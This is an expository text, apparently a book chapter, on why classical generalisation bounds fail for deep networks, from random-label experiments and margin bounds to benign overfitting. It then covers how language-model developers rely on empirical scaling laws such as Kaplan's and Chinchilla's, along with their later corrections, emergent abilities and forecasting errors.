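A guarantee about test error needs a proof of its own, and for large networks the classical proofs give absurd numbers. Take a network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each, trained on 50,000 images. There are $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ ways to set the weights, and with 95% confidence the finite-class bound limits the generalisation gap to

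$$\sqrt{\frac{320{,}000{,}000\,\ln 2+\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 50{,}000}}\approx 47$$

No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The same network would need about 11 billion images to bring the bound down to 0.1.

A 2016 experiment showed why a natural plan for getting a small bound could not work without changes. Although a network could compute an enormous number of functions, theorists thought its architecture and training method might confine it to a small set of simple ones. A better measure of that set would then give a small bound.

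### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten categories, so a photograph of a truck might be labeled a frog. They then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
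|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned the random labels of 95.2% of the training images.

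A short proof shows that even a small network can do this. A network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels for *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. It projects the examples onto a line so that no two coincide, and each of its *n* hidden units switches on just before a different point. The first point activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to match the first label. The second point activates the first two units, so the second output weight can be set to correct the remaining error. Repeating this along the line fits every label. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped as in the experiment, about 102,000 weights are enough.

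The small Inception network had a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points when trained on true labels and 90 when trained on random labels. The two runs used the same architecture, images, number of examples and optimiser. Real photographs with random labels are a valid i.i.d. source, so a bound that holds for every source has to cover them. A bound calculated only from what the two runs share has the same value for both. That value has to be at least 90 points, so the bound cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

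This argument rules out the VC dimension, which depends only on the hypothesis class. Rademacher complexity also depends on the actual images, but it measures how well the class fits random labels, and the experiment shows that this value is close to its maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out uniform stability, the most that replacing one training example could change the loss on any example. It is a worst case over all labels, so it is also the same for both runs.

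Regularisation, meaning any device that discourages complicated solutions, was the other standard explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with and without it. With random cropping of the images and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the small Inception network reached 89.1% on CIFAR-10, against 85.8% with neither. On ImageNet, removing regularisation lowered accuracy more, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but guessing would have scored 0.1%. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay on. Moving from a fully connected network to Inception gained 33 points on CIFAR-10, ten times as much as regularisation added.

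### Bounds from the trained weights

The two runs end with different weights, so theorists turned to bounds that depend on the trained network. They modeled these bounds on the margin bound for linear filters, which depends on the length of the weight vector.

For a deep network, the counterpart of length is how far the network can amplify a change in its input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The bends between layers do not stretch anything, so the product of the spectral norms limits the amplification of the whole network. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ satisfy

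$$\text{test error}\le \text{share of training examples with margin at most }\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{R\,K}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score, and *R* is the greatest length of any input. *K* is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms times a correction for how far each matrix is from a reference matrix chosen in advance. Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derived a similar bound by a different method.

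Bartlett and colleagues tested their measure on AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked much alike, but after dividing by the network's complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as they should be. The measure distinguished the two cases, which VC dimension could not do. Its weakness is that it can grow quickly with depth, because the layers' norms multiply. Five layers with a spectral norm of 3 give a factor of 243, and ten give 59,049.

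### Bounds that grow with more data

A loose bound might still correctly show what makes test error rise or fall. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this for the simplest factor, the amount of training data. They trained five-layer networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one example per step. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

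The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, where *n* is the number of training examples. But the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to *n*, and the weights ended farther from their starting values, so both of the 2017 bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the error by nearly two thirds and made the bounds almost five times as large. The much-criticized parameter-counting bounds, by contrast, shrink as $1/\sqrt n$.

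The bounds also depended on batch size. With 32 examples per step, they did fall as the number of training examples $n$ grew, but only as $n^{-0.23}$, while the test error fell faster, as $n^{-0.44}$. With $n$ fixed at 16,384, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold.

Broader comparisons gave mixed results. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested over 40 complexity measures. Some were promising and others were surprisingly bad. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined individual settings as well as averages, and for each of 24 measures it found at least one setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of training-set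 size, however, so the growth that Nagarajan and Kolter found is not universal.

### The flipped-noise example

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the trouble was uniform convergence itself. To prove that it can fail, they built a learning problem simple enough to work through by hand.

Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1. A few of its features carry a signal, $2yu$, where *u* is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The other *D* features are noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/*D*. The learner is a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. For each of the *n* training examples, it adds *y* times the example to its weights. The perceptron makes the same update, but only after mistakes.

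After training, the signal weights are $2nu$, and the noise weights are the sum of each training example's noise multiplied by its label. On a new example, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2yu=4y$ to the score. The new example's noise is unrelated to the training noise, so its contribution averages zero, with a typical size of $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With 1,024 noise features per training example, that size is 1.

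A training example behaves differently because the weights contain its own noise. The dot product of that noise with itself is its squared length, about 32. The scores in the table are multiplied by the label, so a positive total means the answer is correct.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| From the training set | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
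| From the training set, with the sign of its noise flipped | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The classifier labels all the training examples correctly and mislabels only about 3 in 100,000 new examples. But when the noise in the training examples is flipped, it mislabels every one of them.

Flipping bell-curve noise leaves its probability unchanged, so the flipped training set is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound with confidence 1 − δ may fail on a fraction δ of all possible training sets, but on each of the others it must hold for every function in the class. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all training sets, the bound must hold on both the set and its flipped version. When training on one of these sets goes normally, the resulting classifier has a test error of 0.00003 and an error of 1 on the flipped set, so the bound must be at least 0.99997.

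Shrinking the hypothesis class cannot fix this, because the argument already uses the smallest possible class. That class contains only functions that this learner actually produces, and they can all have tiny test errors. The margin bound for linear filters does not help either. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$ and the training margin is 36, so the term $2BR/\sqrt n$ is about 1.9 for any amount of data.

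Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on, in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more training data. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point. They conjecture that ordinary deep networks also learn a rule that is simple at large scale, with tiny irregularities near the training data.

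### Which bounds the example defeats

The proof covers two-sided uniform convergence, which limits how far test error can be above or below training error. This includes bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and covering numbers, even those that take the training algorithm into account or assign a different value to each function. It also covers the existing ways of applying PAC-Bayes bounds to a single fixed network, one of which cannot give a bound below about 0.22 in the example.

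The proof does not cover a bound that limits test error only from above, which is the direction a user cares about. The flipped sample shows the harmless opposite, where test error is low but error on one sample is high. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no existing technique that was purely one-sided. They also exclude training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, an exclusion that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats. Bounds can also hold for an altered network. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with very few weights, for which classical bounds work well, but those bounds do not apply to the network that training produced.

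Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) developed this last possibility in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a simpler predictor related to the trained one, and bound the difference between the two separately. In the flipped-noise problem, a denoised surrogate has a small uniform bound, which they use to bound the error of the original classifier. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives another way to use uniform convergence for linear models, by considering only interpolators, functions that fit their training data exactly. The flipped sample is then no obstacle, because the classifier gets every point in it wrong and so doesn't interpolate it.

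So a modified form of uniform convergence can still apply if someone knows which part of the predictor is noise. That part is obvious in the constructed example, but nobody knows how to separate it from the rest in a trained image network.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

The linear classifier memorised the noise in its training data and still predicted well, which researchers call benign overfitting. This is closely connected with double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as a model gets more parameters, and both occur in ordinary linear regression.

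Suppose a regression already includes every useful feature, and what remains of the labels is random noise with variance 1. The best prediction of the remainder is zero. Now add *p* meaningless features, all independent bell-curve numbers with variance 1, and fit the remainder of 100 training labels by least squares. When *p* exceeds 100, infinitely many weight vectors fit exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest. On average the extra squared error on new data is

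$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for } p<n-1,\qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ for } p>n+1$$

| Meaningless features | Training error | Extra test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 98 |
| 102 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

Near *p* = 100, the model has almost no choice in how it fits the noise, and the fit usually needs huge weights that ruin the predictions. With 10,000 features, many fits are possible. Any two examples are almost perpendicular, so the model can match each noisy label with a tiny adjustment that hardly affects any other example. Memorising 100 random numbers this way adds 1% of the noise variance to the test error. The first descent in test error happened earlier, while the useful features were being added.

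Overfitting is benign only under certain conditions. If a useful feature has the same variance as each of 10,000 meaningless ones, the shortest solution gives it only about 1% of the correct weight, because spreading the weight over all the features makes the solution shorter. If its variance is 10,000 times as large as theirs, it gets about 99%. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) states the general requirement in terms of effective rank, which for the data as a whole is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. This must be small compared with the number of training examples, *n*. In the second example, it is 2 and *n* is 100. The remaining low-variance directions must also be numerous and similar enough to have a large effective rank of their own. Most of this theory uses the usual Euclidean length of the weights. *Benign Overfitting for General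 Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends it to other measures of length and finds that the outcome can be very different when the data do not follow a bell curve.

Deep networks show similar curves as engineers widen their layers. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also refers to constructions whose curves have any number of peaks. But memorising noise can harm a real network. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily.

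### Wilson's objection

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He traces double descent back at least to 1989. He repeats the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, which fits all the wrong labels and still predicts reasonably well.

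Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty of $\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2$ on its coefficients, where γ is greater than 1. The penalty is much heavier on high powers of *x* than on low ones. The model fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can still use the high powers to fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. The penalty rules out no solution but favors the simplest one that fits. The model's hypothesis class is huge, but its size has little effect on how the model behaves on structured data.

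Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail here. The frameworks he defends replace the size of the function class with a penalty for each function, fixed before anyone sees the data. In the simplest version, ln|*H*| in the finite-class bound becomes ln(1/*P*(*h*)), where *P*(*h*) is the prior probability of the function *h*. If the prior favors functions that can be stored in short computer files, a trained network that compresses well gets a small bound.

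This passes the test that the older measures failed. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information. Anyone with the images and a network that has memorised the labels could recover them, so a file storing that network must, on average, be at least that large. The bound for the memorising network is then at least $\sqrt{166{,}000\ln 2/100{,}000}$, or 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on the true labels may compress to a much smaller file.

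Zhang and colleagues had looked for the explanation in stochastic gradient descent, which in linear models picks the solution with the shortest weight vector. But they noticed that length predicts test error poorly. A linear model that fitted MNIST exactly had a test error of 1.2%, and better features halved the error while the weight vector's length rose from 220 to 390. Wilson doubts that the optimiser is essential. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found some with a low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He attributes this to the space of weights, where solutions that generalise take up far more room than those that don't.

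This history can also be told less forgivingly. The theorists of 2016 set out to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained by gradient descent and to derive bounds that explained how those networks behave in practice, not just to show that good generalisation is logically possible. Nagarajan and Kolter wrote that such a bound should be small, shrink as networks get wider if the error does, apply to the network exactly as trained, grow when labels are random, and shrink with more data as fast as the error does. No bound they surveyed met all five criteria. The random-label experiment had shown that measures of the whole function class could not explain generalisation, the measures that replaced them also failed, and by 2026 the theorists still did not have the explanation they wanted.

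Both accounts are largely right, because they address different questions. Wilson shows that no theorem was contradicted and that a known framework can distinguish a network that learned from one that memorised. But his bounds apply only to a network that has already been trained. They certify that this network is simple but don't explain why training on photographs produced a simple one, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly. He also lists what he thinks is distinctive about deep networks, above all that they learn their own measure of similarity between inputs. The engineer no longer supplies that measure as a kernel, so an explanation of deep learning must also account for how the network learns it.

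### A separate complexity for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, try to build that learned similarity into the bound. They feed the training examples through the network and, at each layer, count how many directions the resulting features really use. This count is the effective dimension, $d_{\text{eff}}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the generalisation gap is at most

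$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,d_{\text{eff}}(l-1)}$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer *l* and $d_{\text{eff}}(l-1)$ is the effective dimension of the features it receives. In their widest MNIST network, several layers with 4,096 units used only 12 to 22 directions. With 22 directions, such a layer contributes about 180,000 to the sum, though it has almost 17 million weights.

Li and Xu call the full version of this sum the Riemannian dimension. They calculated it for residual networks (ResNets, whose layers add corrections to their inputs) trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the square root of the ratio of this dimension to the number of training images, 50,000.

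| Network | Weights | Measured gap | VC estimate | Riemannian dimension | Implied limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 7.5 points | 67 million | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 6.4 points | 651 million | 5.2 million | 10 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 5.8 points | 2,723 million | 2.6 million | 7 |

The VC estimate rises as the gap shrinks, while the Riemannian dimension mostly follows the gap. This is progress on one item of Nagarajan and Kolter's list, but a bound of 7 is still vacuous, and the Riemannian dimension exceeds the number of weights for every ResNet tested. On MNIST, the Riemannian dimension fell as the networks widened, but the measured gap varied between 1.6 and 2.2 points with no clear trend.

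The theorem's unconditional form depends on the features of all possible inputs, which nobody can observe. A version that uses only the training data holds only if unseen inputs occupy nearly the same directions as the seen ones, and Li and Xu leave proving this as an open problem. They prove their results for fully connected networks, so the ResNet figures are an extrapolation. Like everyone else in this line of work, they also assume i.i.d. data.

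### Language models

The hard part of the problem is different for language models. Many have more training tokens than weights, so they are not overparameterised in the sense that matters here. A model might have 100 billion 16-bit weights and be trained on 10 trillion tokens. If the tokens were independent, even the crude finite-class bound would limit the gap between its training and test error rates for next-token prediction to 0.24, far below the 47 for the image network.

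But tokens are not independent. Each one depends on the words before it, which is why prediction works. If we instead assume that documents of 1,000 tokens are independent, there are only 10 billion examples, and the bound rises to 7.4. Even that assumption is too generous, since web pages copy and quote one another. Wilson points to newer bounds that allow for dependence between tokens, so this difficulty may be manageable.

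Distribution shift is a harder problem. Developers train a model on web pages, books and code, adjust it with further training, and then release it to people who ask for medical advice or let it run software on their behalf. Those requests come from a different distribution than the web pages, and the model also has to continue text that includes its own earlier output. Even a perfect bound for the training text would limit only how often the model mispredicts the next token of similar text, not how often it gives a dangerous answer.

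## Scaling laws in place of bounds, 2017 to 2026

A company training a large language model has to choose the model's size and the amount of training text, and it can usually afford only one attempt. The bounds available so far have been too loose to guide that choice, although some newer ones tighten as models grow. Engineers instead train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve to the size they can afford.

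### Learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of each data set, roughly doubling the amount each time, and looked for the best model at every step. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law over a wide range,

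$$\text{error}\approx a\,m^{-b}$$

where *m* is the number of training examples and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The spam filter whose error fell by a quarter with every doubling of its data follows such a law with *b* = 0.415.

Theorists had predicted the power law but not its exponent, *b*. Most of their results gave *b* as 0.5 or 1, while the measured values usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35, with language models at the low end. Halving the error takes four times as much data if *b* is 0.5, about seven times as much if it is 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much if it is 0.07.

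Better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two different kinds of word-prediction network, for example, had almost identical exponents. A team could therefore compare designs on small data sets and expect the winner to stay ahead on large ones, as long as the small sets were large enough for the networks to learn from. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet networks did little better than guessing.

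Hestness and colleagues also used the line to find mistakes. When their larger language models fell short of it, they adjusted the batch size and step size, which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the law hard to refute, because one can always attribute a result off the line to poor tuning.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method at OpenAI to model size and computation. The loss of a language model is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With plenty of text, the loss of a model with *N* parameters was close to

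$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra computation should go into model size. By their account, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

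DeepMind then trained more than 400 models to check the advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

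"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) based the form of its loss formula, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, on the classical split of the error, and fitted the constants to experimental results. *E* is the loss of the best possible predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the approximation error of a model with *N* parameters. The third, where *D* is the number of training tokens, combines the statistical and optimisation errors, since the model sees each piece of text about once. Theory for simpler cases suggests an exponent of ½ in both of these terms, but the measured exponents were smaller.

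For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives

$$1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token. For Gopher, the same sum is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09.

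Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, with about the same amount of compute as Gopher. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection and scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The result supports their advice, though it comes from comparing only two large runs. Chinchilla also used a somewhat better optimiser, so not all of the gain came from the new balance between model size and amount of training text.

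### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's step-size schedule caused the discrepancy between their results. Engineers usually shrink the step size gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had planned that decline for very long runs, so shorter runs ended before the step size had shrunk much. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's procedure, then changed it piece by piece, measuring the exponent *a* in the rule that the best model size grows as (computation)$^a$.

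| Procedure | Exponent *a* |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the step-size decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, step size and Adam for each model, with no decline | 0.50 |

When counting computation, Kaplan's team had left out the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. That layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. Their warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of an entire run for some small models. Their batches were so large that small models trained for only a few hundred steps. These choices distorted the small runs most, which changed the slope of the fitted line. The step-size schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues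 had blamed made little difference.

A change in the fitted line's slope matters because planners extrapolate so far. Kaplan's published exponent, which includes a correction for batch size, was 0.73. With a thousand times the computation, planners using that exponent would train a model 155 times larger, compared with 32 times larger for an exponent of 0.5.

### Errors in the Hoffmann fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the Hoffmann formula's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The formula, with its printed constants, fitted these points badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical data set.

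The other fault was that the optimiser fitting the five constants stopped before it had converged, because the researchers had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. It also stopped early in the repeated fits that measured uncertainty, which made the results look far too certain. The reported range for one exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their fit keeps the form of the formula but changes the constants to *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

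For Chinchilla this gives 1.82 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.97. The prediction changes by only 0.04, but the recommended balance of model size and text changes much more. A budget is best spent when a slightly larger model and slightly more text would help equally, which happens when $\alpha A/N^\alpha=\beta B/D^\beta$. Under the old constants, the two sides for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.046, so it should have had more text, about 70 tokens per parameter. Under the new constants, both sides are about 0.028, which agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used and with Hoffmann's two other methods.

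The new fit also raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, so the part of Chinchilla's loss that further scaling could remove shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. Two fits can therefore predict nearly the same loss for an existing model but differ by about a third in how much further scaling could reduce it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter holds under sizeable changes to the analysis. But the rule minimises only training compute, and a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter.

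### Compared with a bound

A scaling law is accurate enough for planning spending, but unlike a bound, it has no proof and no stated range of validity. Researchers fit each law to one kind of model, one mixture of text and one training procedure.

Kaplan and colleagues showed that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. The loss they predicted from computation fell faster than the loss they predicted from the amount of text, and the two curves crossed at about a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Beyond that point, the computation law predicted a lower loss than the text law allowed.

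A close fit within the measured range is weak evidence about what lies outside it. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival formula on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error on the most distant extrapolations was about three times its error inside the range. The rival nearly halved the error inside the range but was hardly better on the distant runs. An ordinary confidence interval would not reveal this problem, because it allows for noise in the runs but assumes the formula is right.

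The laws also concern only average loss. Chinchilla was better than Gopher at 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse at four, including formal logic and moral scenarios. Its lower loss did not make its writing less toxic either. When Hoffmann and colleagues had both models write 25,000 passages without a prompt, an automatic classifier gave them almost the same average toxicity score, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

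### Emergent abilities

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to the paper, extrapolating the results of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

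In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
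| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, steady progress on individual tokens looks like a long failure followed by a sudden success. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods of this kind. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores rose gradually instead of jumping.

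This explains many of the jumps, but it does not remove the practical problem. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and users care when the whole answer becomes reliable. A forecaster could in principle measure accuracy per token in small models and extrapolate it, but small errors would grow. If the forecast were 90% per token and the truth were 95%, the forecaster would expect 35% of ten-token answers to be correct instead of 60%. Scoring also does not seem to explain every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even under scores that change smoothly.

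### Forecasts that fell short

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. In 2021, one group predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before then. Both predictions were higher than most other people's. He did better at forecasting the length of software tasks that models can complete. His prediction of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October.

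Todd gives two reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. He had also expected low scores to rise in a straight line. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be close to a rapid rise.

None of this contradicts the Hoffmann formula, which does not predict performance on mathematics problems. Todd attributes recent progress to training on text, reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model is answering, and software that lets models work as agents. The formula covers only the loss from training on text, so even a perfect forecast of it would have left out much of what produced the 94%.

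### Where the exponents come from

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law and hoped for a theory that would explain them, as statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases. Simon and colleagues similarly group scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and still count predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems. With a successful theory, researchers could calculate the exponents from the data or the network before training a model.

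In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation. Suppose the data vary in *d* independent directions and a network with *N* parameters divides the space into about *N* cells. Each cell is then about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. A straight-line approximation inside a cell has an error proportional to the width squared, and the loss grows with the square of that error, so the loss above its floor shrinks as $N^{-4/d}$.

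Testing this requires knowing the exponent. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 directions, and Hoffmann's 0.34 implies about 12. Much of the difference comes from the floor *E*, which Kaplan's formula leaves out. A formula without a floor, fitted to Hoffmann's curve with unlimited text, would give an exponent of 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, and Kaplan's value lies in that range. A theory of the exponent therefore depends on an estimate of the floor, which the early theories did not provide. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis, points out that they explained the power law but not why the error levels off.

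Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often to predict text. If the *k*-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, learning the first *n* leaves a loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The network can learn each skill suddenly while its total loss falls smoothly, so emergent abilities and scaling laws could both be real.

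A 2025 theory by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore at MIT starts from the network instead. A language model represents far more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. For a layer of width *w*, the average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/*w*, and the loss caused by the overlap falls at the same rate. If engineers add layers in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as $w^3$, so the loss falls with the number of parameters with an exponent of 1/3. This is very close to the measured 0.34, but it is limited evidence for the theory because a different mechanism could also produce 1/3.

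In 2026 Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues derived the exponent for data from statistics of the text. Suppose the correlation between two tokens *n* places apart falls as $n^{-r}$. In a sample of *D* tokens, chance produces correlations of about $D^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect real ones only between tokens up to about $D^{1/(2r)}$ places apart. If using *n* tokens of context brings the best possible loss to within about $n^{-s}$ of its floor, the loss above the floor should shrink as $D^{-s/(2r)}$. Researchers can measure both *r* and *s* before training. The prediction matched small language models on two collections of text, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards. It covers only the effect of more data, and nobody has shown that it holds for the largest models.

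### Reinforcement learning

Success rates in reinforcement learning cannot follow a power law forever, because they cannot exceed 100%. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the training of language models on problems with checkable answers:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

Here *C* is the computation used, $R_0$ the starting success rate, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computation needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $R_{\max}$, and *k* the steepness. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and *k* is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 1,000 processor-hours, it reaches 40% after 1,000 processor-hours and 56% after 9,000.

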